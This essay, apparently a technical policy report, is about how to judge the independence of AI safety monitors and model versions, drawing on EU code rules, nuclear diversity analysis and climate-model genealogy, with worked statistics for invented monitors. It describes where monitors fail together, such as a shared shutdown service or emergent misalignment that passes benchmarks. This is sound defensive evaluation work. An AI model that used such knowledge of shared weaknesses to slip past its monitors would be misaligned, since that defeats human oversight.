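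A threshold like this is useful for assigning duties because a company can calculate it before testing anything and know whether it has to document and assess the result. It was never meant to predict whether two systems fail on the same cases, and would often be wrong if used that way. If a company spends half of Heron's training computation on modifying Heron, the modified model has a new provider, but its weights still derive from Heron's training run and it may well miss the same attacks. Two assistants that Heron's developer builds from one pretrained checkpoint are legally one model, even if post-training has given them quite different weaknesses. Heron and Kestrel are legally separate models no matter how many tests, logs and switches they share.

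### Reduced testing under the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to demonstrate compliance. When a developer assesses risk, the code generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk. But when the developer compares models, the word means a single version, which is the right unit for deciding whether tests of one model may stand for another.

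Under the code, a developer completes a full risk assessment before releasing a model but needn't repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. It can skip further work, including evaluation by independent outsiders, if the model meets three conditions for counting as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must judge this separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

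1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer may disregard a negligible margin of error and minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

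The developer also has to leave a wide margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The benchmark condition makes sense for dangerous abilities, because a model that knows no more about weapons than its predecessor is unlikely to be more help in building one. The condition works less well for behaviour. Lu and colleagues' branches had nearly equal scores just before they diverged, and a model with emergent misalignment could also meet the condition, since fine-tuning may have changed what it tends to do without making it more capable. The third condition covers such tendencies, but only if the developer knows about the difference and could foresee its effect. A developer that never looks for side effects of fine-tuning will find this condition easier to meet.

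The reference model may not have had a full assessment either. The code accepts any model released before the code was published in July 2025, if the developer knows enough about the model and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The rules for later changes are stricter. A developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation at the time of use. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can also be grounds for an update. This seems right to me, because a developer that relies on a similar model's good test results should also have to account for that model's failures.

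The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent its first formal requests for information within weeks, and some of them asked about independent external evaluations.

### Results from differently tuned versions

The code itself uses tests of one version of a model as evidence about another. Evaluators must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to help with any request. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain a great deal of information about them, so evaluators test a version that doesn't refuse and assume that the released version is no more capable.

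This works in only one direction. If the unrestricted version can't design a weapon, the released version probably can't either, unless later training added to its abilities. But results from the unrestricted version can't show how well the released version refuses harmful requests, and the code requires separate tests of the safeguards, including under attack.

A measurement of what the bare model can do applies to both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because they share weights, but a measurement of how many harmful requests get through applies only to the one tested. The early 5.2 version that METR tested was stronger at AI research than the released one, so if it was too weak in that area to be dangerous, the released model should be too. The same inference would be unsafe for honesty or following instructions, since a weaker model isn't necessarily better behaved.

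A developer that uses test results from an earlier version of a model as evidence about the released one should name the exact version it tested, list what changed afterwards, and explain whether the results are more likely to overstate or understate the released model's risk.

### A procedure for reusing results

When Heron's developer wants to reuse old results for a new version, it can proceed as follows.

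1. Find the last version that went through every test, and list everything that has changed since.
2. Choose the tests most likely to reveal an effect of those changes.
3. Decide how much worse the new version may do on each test.
4. Run both versions on the same cases, and have the same judge score both.
5. Reuse the remaining results if the new version stays within every limit. Otherwise, repeat all the tests.

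The table suggests where to start for some common changes.

| What has changed | What to repeat first |
|---|---|
| Text near the end of pretraining | Refusal tests, once all post-training is finished |
| Fine-tuning on a narrow task | Broad tests of behaviour, plus prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data |
| Safety training | The search for the most effective attack |
| Tools or permissions | Tests in the scaffold that customers use |
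| Computation allowed per answer | Tests of dangerous abilities |
| A filter or monitor | Attacks on the assembled system |

The search for attacks is on the list because its results carry over between models less well than average scores do. Even between Chang and colleagues' twin models, the best attack template differed in a third of cases.

#### Setting and checking a limit

Take the two checkpoints of Heron Guard from the earlier example, which missed 30 and 31 of the same 1,000 dangerous actions, with 28 misses in common. Suppose the developer decided beforehand that it could accept an increase of up to 1 percentage point in the miss rate. Let b be the number of actions that only the new version misses, c the number that only the old version misses, and n the total. The increase in the miss rate is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately

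√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here b is 3 and c is 2, so the increase is 0.1 points and the standard error is 0.22 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper bound of about 0.5 points, with 95 percent confidence. The formula slightly understates this bound when the versions disagree on so few actions, but a more exact method gives about 0.6 points, so the new version is within the limit.

Testing both versions on the same actions makes a large difference. With the same miss rates on two separate sets of 1,000 actions, the upper limit would have been 1.4 points, and the developer would have had to repeat all the tests.

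A small test rarely finds a significant difference between two versions of a model, so the lack of one isn't enough to let tests of the old version stand for the new one. If both versions miss the same 3 actions out of 100, the test shows no difference, but by the 3/n rule the new version could still be missing up to about 3 percent of actions that the old one catches.

The limit should depend on how much extra harm the developer can accept, even if ordinary variation between versions then triggers a full retest. In the study of twins, the average rate of non-refusal varied across repetitions of the safety training with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so two repetitions would differ by more than 1 point about three quarters of the time. Those differences arise by chance, but they still leave some customers with a worse model.

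The procedure compares each version with the last one that went through every test, because comparing it with the previous month's version would also let small changes build up. Twelve updates that each raise the miss rate by half a point would all stay within a limit of 1 point, but together they would raise it by 6 points.

If the new version exceeds a limit, the developer has good reason to repeat all the tests, not only those closest to the change, because emergent misalignment affects behaviour that has no obvious connection to the fine-tuning.

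## Define the families and report how many there are

A developer with five monitors will eventually have to tell a regulator or a customer how many of them are independent. Tracing links between the monitors and measuring how often they fail together provide the evidence, but someone still has to decide which systems to group together and how to turn the groups into a number. Nuclear engineers and climate scientists faced this problem before AI developers did. Nuclear regulators classify how a backup differs from the main system, while climate scientists trace their models' ancestry and use the models' errors to calculate an effective number of models.

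### Kinds of diversity in nuclear regulation

A reactor's protection system detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down. When plants began to replace analogue circuits with computers, engineers worried that a single software error could disable every copy of the system at once. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes six kinds of diversity and ranks the differences within each kind by how much they help. The last column of the table below gives a comparable difference between AI safeguards.

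| Kind | Most effective difference | Least effective difference | Comparable AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangement of components | A set of text rules and a language model |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of the same design | Models from separate training runs |
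| Function | Different mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different response times | Blocking a deletion and restoring the data from a backup |
| People | Different companies | Different testers or installers | Release tests by different teams |
| Signals | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | The same quantity, sensed by a second set of similar sensors | The text of a command and a record of its effects |
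| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages | Different procedures for reaching a verdict |

Two checkpoints from one training run can fairly be described as "different versions of the same design", which ranks last among the equipment differences. Two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above the same design from two manufacturers, so a difference in company matters less than a difference in design. In the extreme case, Preckshot notes, two suppliers may relabel and sell circuit boards that a third company made.

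In Preckshot's method, the analyst divides the protection system into blocks and treats two blocks as identical unless a common failure is acceptably unlikely. Anyone who claims that two blocks are diverse has to document the reasons. The analyst then assumes that all the identical blocks fail at once, in the most harmful credible way, and checks whether the rest of the plant can keep the reactor within its safety limits. The method doesn't require estimating a correlation.

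The method did not specify how much diversity is enough, and plant owners found it hard to apply. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) therefore surveyed reactors and other industries, expanded the six kinds of diversity to seven, with 25 criteria, and set out three acceptable strategies. Strategy A combines different technologies, as at Sizewell in Britain, which has a digital protection system and an analogue backup. Strategy B combines different approaches within one technology, as at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, where one system uses ordinary processors and the other uses programmable logic chips. Strategy C uses different processor designs.

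All three strategies are acceptable, but A requires seven deliberate differences, B nine and C twelve. The more alike the basic technologies are, the more the developer has to vary everything else. The same principle makes sense for AI, where two language models should need more evidence of independence than a language model and a set of text rules.

Counting the differences between two systems doesn't measure how often they fail together. Part of the NRC's scoring method converts ranks into weights, so that the top-ranked of three differences gets 0.50, the second 0.33 and the third 0.17, regardless of their effect on actual failures. The NRC acknowledges that nobody can yet quantify how much diversity helps. AI evaluators can run two monitors on thousands of attacks to see whether they fail together, whereas reactor engineers can't cause thousands of accidents. The nuclear categories are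 therefore most useful to AI evaluators as a checklist of where to look for common causes of failure before testing.

### Families of climate models

Climate scientists routinely average the projections of many models. Climate Extremes' *How to avoid overconfidence in climate model ensembles* points out that whether agreement between models is a sign of robustness depends on how independent the models are.

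*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped climate models by the temperature and rainfall patterns they produced. Models from the same institution were strongly similar, as were successive versions of a model and models that shared an atmospheric component. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some shared code with other models. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma and colleagues, 2023) traced the models' code and identified 12 main families. It proposes weighting models by family, so that a model with many descendants doesn't dominate the average.

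Ancestry explains only part of the similarity, though. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared the errors of 24 models in simulating 35 features of the recent climate, such as rainfall and cloud cover. The 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones by one method and about 9 by another. Two runs of the same model had errors with a correlation of about 0.93, so the second run added very little. But when they removed six models that had close relatives in the group, the effective number rose by less than 10 percent. Models from separate institutions still had a lot in common, much as language models from different companies do.

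These estimates also leave out the error pattern that all the models share. Pennell and Reichler subtracted it to find the remaining similarities. When they kept it in, one of their methods gave an effective number of only three to four. A safety evaluator should keep it in, because redundancy is supposed to stop attacks from getting past every monitor.

The effective number also varied from about 3 to 15 depending on which feature of the climate was considered, so an evaluator shouldn't expect an effective number from tests of dangerous code to hold for tests of data theft.

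Climate models also give a good reason not to dismiss imperfect diversity. The average of all the models is generally more accurate than any single one, though a result common to every model may reflect a shared error (RealClimate, 2018). An average of 24 models can be well worth having even if it carries much less information than 24 independent models would.

### Counting the families in a stack

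The nuclear method looks for links in the design and the climate method measures the effects of those links, so an evaluator can combine them for a redundancy claim as follows.

1. State the claim and list the exact version of every system it relies on.
2. For each pair of systems, look for links in training, then in selection, then in actuation. Count an unknown link as a shared one.
3. Form the three sets of families separately. If A has a link to B and B has one to C, put all three in one family.
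4. Suppose that all the members of a family fail on the same case, and note which safeguards remain. Repeat this for every family.
5. Run all the systems on the same cases and count the joint failures.
6. Report the number of families of each kind next to the joint failure rate.

Suppose Heron's developer has five monitors: two versions of Heron Guard from one training run, a small monitor distilled from both, a monitor called Kestrel, and another company's model, Osprey. Checks have ruled out any other shared weights or teachers, so the monitors form three training families. The developer chose the first four with one safety test. Osprey's maker won't disclose its tests, so all five count as one selection family. They also form one actuation family, because they share a log and a shutdown service.

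The developer should report all three numbers, since "three independent families" would hide the shared test and the shared switch. As step 4 shows, if the Heron Guard family misses an attack, Kestrel and Osprey may still catch it, but if the shutdown service breaks, no monitor can stop anything. Preckshot likewise assumes that diverse systems fail together if they depend on each other.

The measurements in step 5 can weaken a claim of independence that seemed plausible, as when leading judges from different companies turned out to have an error correlation of 0.42. They can also show that two members of a family rarely fail together. The developer can then use the measured rate for the kinds of attack it tested, but it should keep both members in the same family, because an untested attack may exploit something they have in common.

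When one system reviews another's work, step 5 needs a different measure. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. A result of 1 indicates independence. If Kestrel misses 20 percent of the flaws in Heron's code but 5 percent of the flaws that testers planted, the ratio is 4. The planted flaws have to be similar in kind to Heron's, or the ratio may be high only because they were easier to spot.

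Ghanem also lists six things AI systems can share, two of which fall outside the three families. One is the type of method, such as learning from data or applying fixed rules. The other is the standard the systems check against. If a company's written policy omits a kind of harm, all monitors that follow the policy may allow that harm, however the company trained them. An evaluator should record such common causes separately.

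### Two effective numbers for five monitors

Suppose each of the five monitors misses 5 percent of attacks, and their failures have these correlations.

| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Distilled | Kestrel | Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Guard 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Distilled | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kestrel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Osprey | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

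One of Pennell and Reichler's methods uses the eigenvalues of such a table, which show how the models' variation divides among separate patterns. If n models are unrelated, there are n eigenvalues of 1. If the models are identical, one eigenvalue is n and the rest are zero. The effective number is

n_eff = (Σλ)²/Σλ²,

where λ stands for the eigenvalues. They always add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. So there is no need to calculate the eigenvalues, and the formula becomes

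n_eff = n²/Σr².

Here the five diagonal entries contribute 5 and each of the other correlations appears twice, so the sum is 5 + 2(0.95² + 2 × 0.6² + 7 × 0.3²) = 9.5, and 25/9.5 is 2.6.

The formula used earlier for checkpoints of one run gives a different answer. The average correlation between two different monitors is 0.425, so n_eff = 5/(1 + 4 × 0.425) = 1.9. This formula is equivalent to n²/Σr, while the eigenvalue formula squares each correlation. Squaring hardly changes a correlation of 0.95 but reduces one of 0.3 to 0.09, so the eigenvalue formula lowers the count a lot for near-duplicates and very little for moderately similar models. For a very large number of models with pairwise correlations of 0.3, the eigenvalue formula gives about 11 and the average-correlation formula gives 3.3.

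The 1.9 measures the precision of a simple average of the five monitors' scores, so an evaluator who averages scores should use it. The 2.6 measures how many distinct patterns of error the monitors have. The difference between the two formulas is clearest when correlations are negative. If two models' errors have a correlation of −0.5, they tend to cancel out, and the average of the two is as precise as the average of four independent models. The eigenvalue formula gives 1.6 for the same pair, because any correlation lowers its result, even one that makes the average more precise.

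Neither number measures protection. If the developer switches off one of the two Heron Guards, the effective number rises from 1.85 to 1.95 by one formula and from 2.63 to 2.85 by the other, because the near-duplicates then have less weight. But if any single monitor can halt Heron, switching one off can't reduce the number of attacks that get through.

The developer also has to count the attacks that get past all five monitors, because pairwise correlations can't determine that number for three or more safeguards. Given this table, it could be anywhere from zero to 1.7 percent of attacks, the share that Kestrel and Osprey both miss.

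### Three grades of claim

A developer can then choose wording that fits its evidence. The table lists three grades of claim about a group of monitors in which any one monitor can block an action.

| Grade | Wording | Evidence needed | Miss rate to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "These monitors differ in the ways listed. We have not measured how often they fail together." | A list of known differences, shared links and unknown links | That of the best single monitor |
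| Medium | "Of n attacks of this kind, k got past every monitor. The joint miss rate is below u with 95 percent confidence." | The same list, plus a test in which every monitor sees every attack and a test of the assembled system | u, for attacks of that kind |
| Strong | "These monitors share no known or unresolved link in training, selection or actuation. Their joint miss rate is less than twice what independence implies." | Checks of ancestry, tests and switches, a large joint test, and testers who try to defeat the whole system | The measured upper limit, for attacks of that kind |

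The weak claim is honest, and readers can use it to decide what to test. The medium claim is enough for most decisions, because customers care how many attacks get through, not whether the monitors meet a definition of independence. A developer can make the medium claim even for monitors in the same family if it discloses the links between them.

The strong claim becomes harder to support as the monitors improve. The test of 2,400 attacks described earlier is large enough for two independent monitors that each miss 5 percent of attacks. If each misses 1 percent, the developer needs about 60,000 attacks.

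### Is a stronger safeguard better than a different one?

This effort would sometimes be better spent on making the monitors more accurate. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that misses 5 percent of attacks and can add one of the three below. The unrelated ones still have a correlation of 0.1 with the existing safeguard, because some attacks are hard for any safeguard to catch.

| Second safeguard | Misses alone | Correlation | Both miss | Share of the first one's misses it catches |
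|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related and strong | 2% | 0.6 | 1.9% | 61% |
| Unrelated | 10% | 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| Unrelated and weak | 25% | 0.1 | 2.2% | 56% |

The unrelated safeguard that misses 10 percent of attacks is the best addition, even though it misses five times as many as the strong one. But with a correlation of 0.1, it is the better choice only if it misses less than about 21 percent of attacks.

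The strong safeguard misses 2 percent of attacks by itself, so pairing it with the original adds almost no benefit, and it makes more sense as a replacement. If the developer replaces the original with it and adds the unrelated safeguard that misses 10 percent, only 0.6 percent of attacks get past both, provided that their correlation is also 0.1. A developer therefore doesn't always have to choose between strength and diversity, and should usually improve its main safeguard and then look for a different one to add.

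It also has to test whether the second safeguard is different. Ghanem describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues on programs written by twelve AI models. Majority votes among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as they would have if the programs had been independent. The result depended much more on which models the researchers combined than on the programming language or the prompts.

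Preckshot warns that diversity and quality are separate issues. An organisation with little experience of reactor protection may build a system very different from the main one, but may also make basic mistakes. The same could happen if a developer chose an obscure model as a monitor mainly because it came from another company.

In the NRC's survey, NASA and aircraft manufacturers relied more on their highly mature development processes than on diversity, although some aircraft use different processors for flight control. This is a good argument for putting strength ahead of diversity where such processes exist. It is less persuasive for AI monitors, because developers can't inspect a model's weights for errors as engineers inspect a flight program, and new models replace old ones within months.

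### Cost and the critique of defence-in-depth

The survey also found that size, weight, power and cost limit diversity in other industries. AI developers have similar constraints. A new pretraining run can take months. Each extra monitor adds computation and delay to every action it checks, and it may also block harmless actions. If two monitors each wrongly block 1 percent of harmless actions, together they can block up to 2 percent.

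There are cheaper ways to add diversity. Ghanem recommends conventional tools, such as programs that detect memory errors, because they don't learn from the same data as language models and so don't tend to miss the same problems. But their coverage is limited, since a tool that finds memory errors won't detect that a program gives the wrong person access to a file. Separate permissions and backups can also limit the damage when every monitor fails.

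Dung and Mai, whose calculation with ten safety techniques appeared at the beginning, argue that AI companies' layers of safety measures don't amount to defence-in-depth because they aren't independent. They found that the companies' usual safety methods tend to fail together in some fairly foreseeable situations. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published documents committing them to defence-in-depth, according to the science journalism site Foom. Dung told Foom that there "has not been much systematic thinking" about what the approach means for AI.

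Layers can be useful without being independent, but the benefit may be small. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, for example, six safeguards together did only slightly better than the best one alone, or no better. A company that calls such a stack defence-in-depth should publish the combined figure, so that readers don't assume a much larger benefit.

The critique concerns methods for making models behave well, but companies also use filters, access controls and human review, which could provide the missing independence. Yang's text rules, for example, showed almost no correlation with AI judges. However, these safeguards could also share a log, a policy or a switch with everything else, so adding more of them doesn't answer the critique.

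Nuclear regulators ask for a documented reason to think that one cause won't disable both safety systems, and an analysis of what happens if it does. They don't require proof that the systems are independent. AI companies could provide the same reasoning and analysis now, though they might also object that the standard is too demanding for a young field because nobody can prove that two AI safeguards are independent. If a company has done the analysis but keeps it private, outsiders have no basis for accepting more than a weak claim.

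### A one-page report

The NRC's form for describing a pair of systems marks each difference as intentional, inherent or not applicable. This distinction is useful because a developer may accidentally remove a difference that nobody planned. The template below uses the same distinction, and its right-hand column contains invented entries for Heron's five monitors.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and grade | Dangerous commands rarely get past all five monitors (medium) |
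| Systems | Exact versions of both Heron Guards, the distilled monitor, Kestrel and Osprey |
| What counts as a failure | The command runs before any monitor or person stops it |
| Training families | 3: the Heron Guards and the distilled monitor; Kestrel; Osprey |
| Selection families | 1: four monitors share a test, and Osprey's tests are unknown |
| Actuation families | 1: all five use one log and one shutdown service |
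| Unknown links | Osprey's release tests and reward signals |
| Other common causes | Public training text; one written policy on dangerous commands |
| Intentional differences | Kestrel sees the effects of a command instead of its text |
| Inherent differences | Osprey's developer used its own data and methods |
| Individual misses | 120 of 2,400 attacks for each monitor (5 percent) |
| Joint misses | 12 of 2,400 attacks got past all five (0.5 percent; upper limit 0.8 percent) |
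| Deliberate attacks | Five testers worked for 40 hours and found two new attacks that got past all five |
| Effective number | 1.9, for averaging the monitors' scores only |
| If a whole family fails | Heron Guard family: Kestrel and Osprey remain. Shutdown service: nothing remains |
| When to test again | After any change to a monitor, its instructions, the log or the shutdown service |
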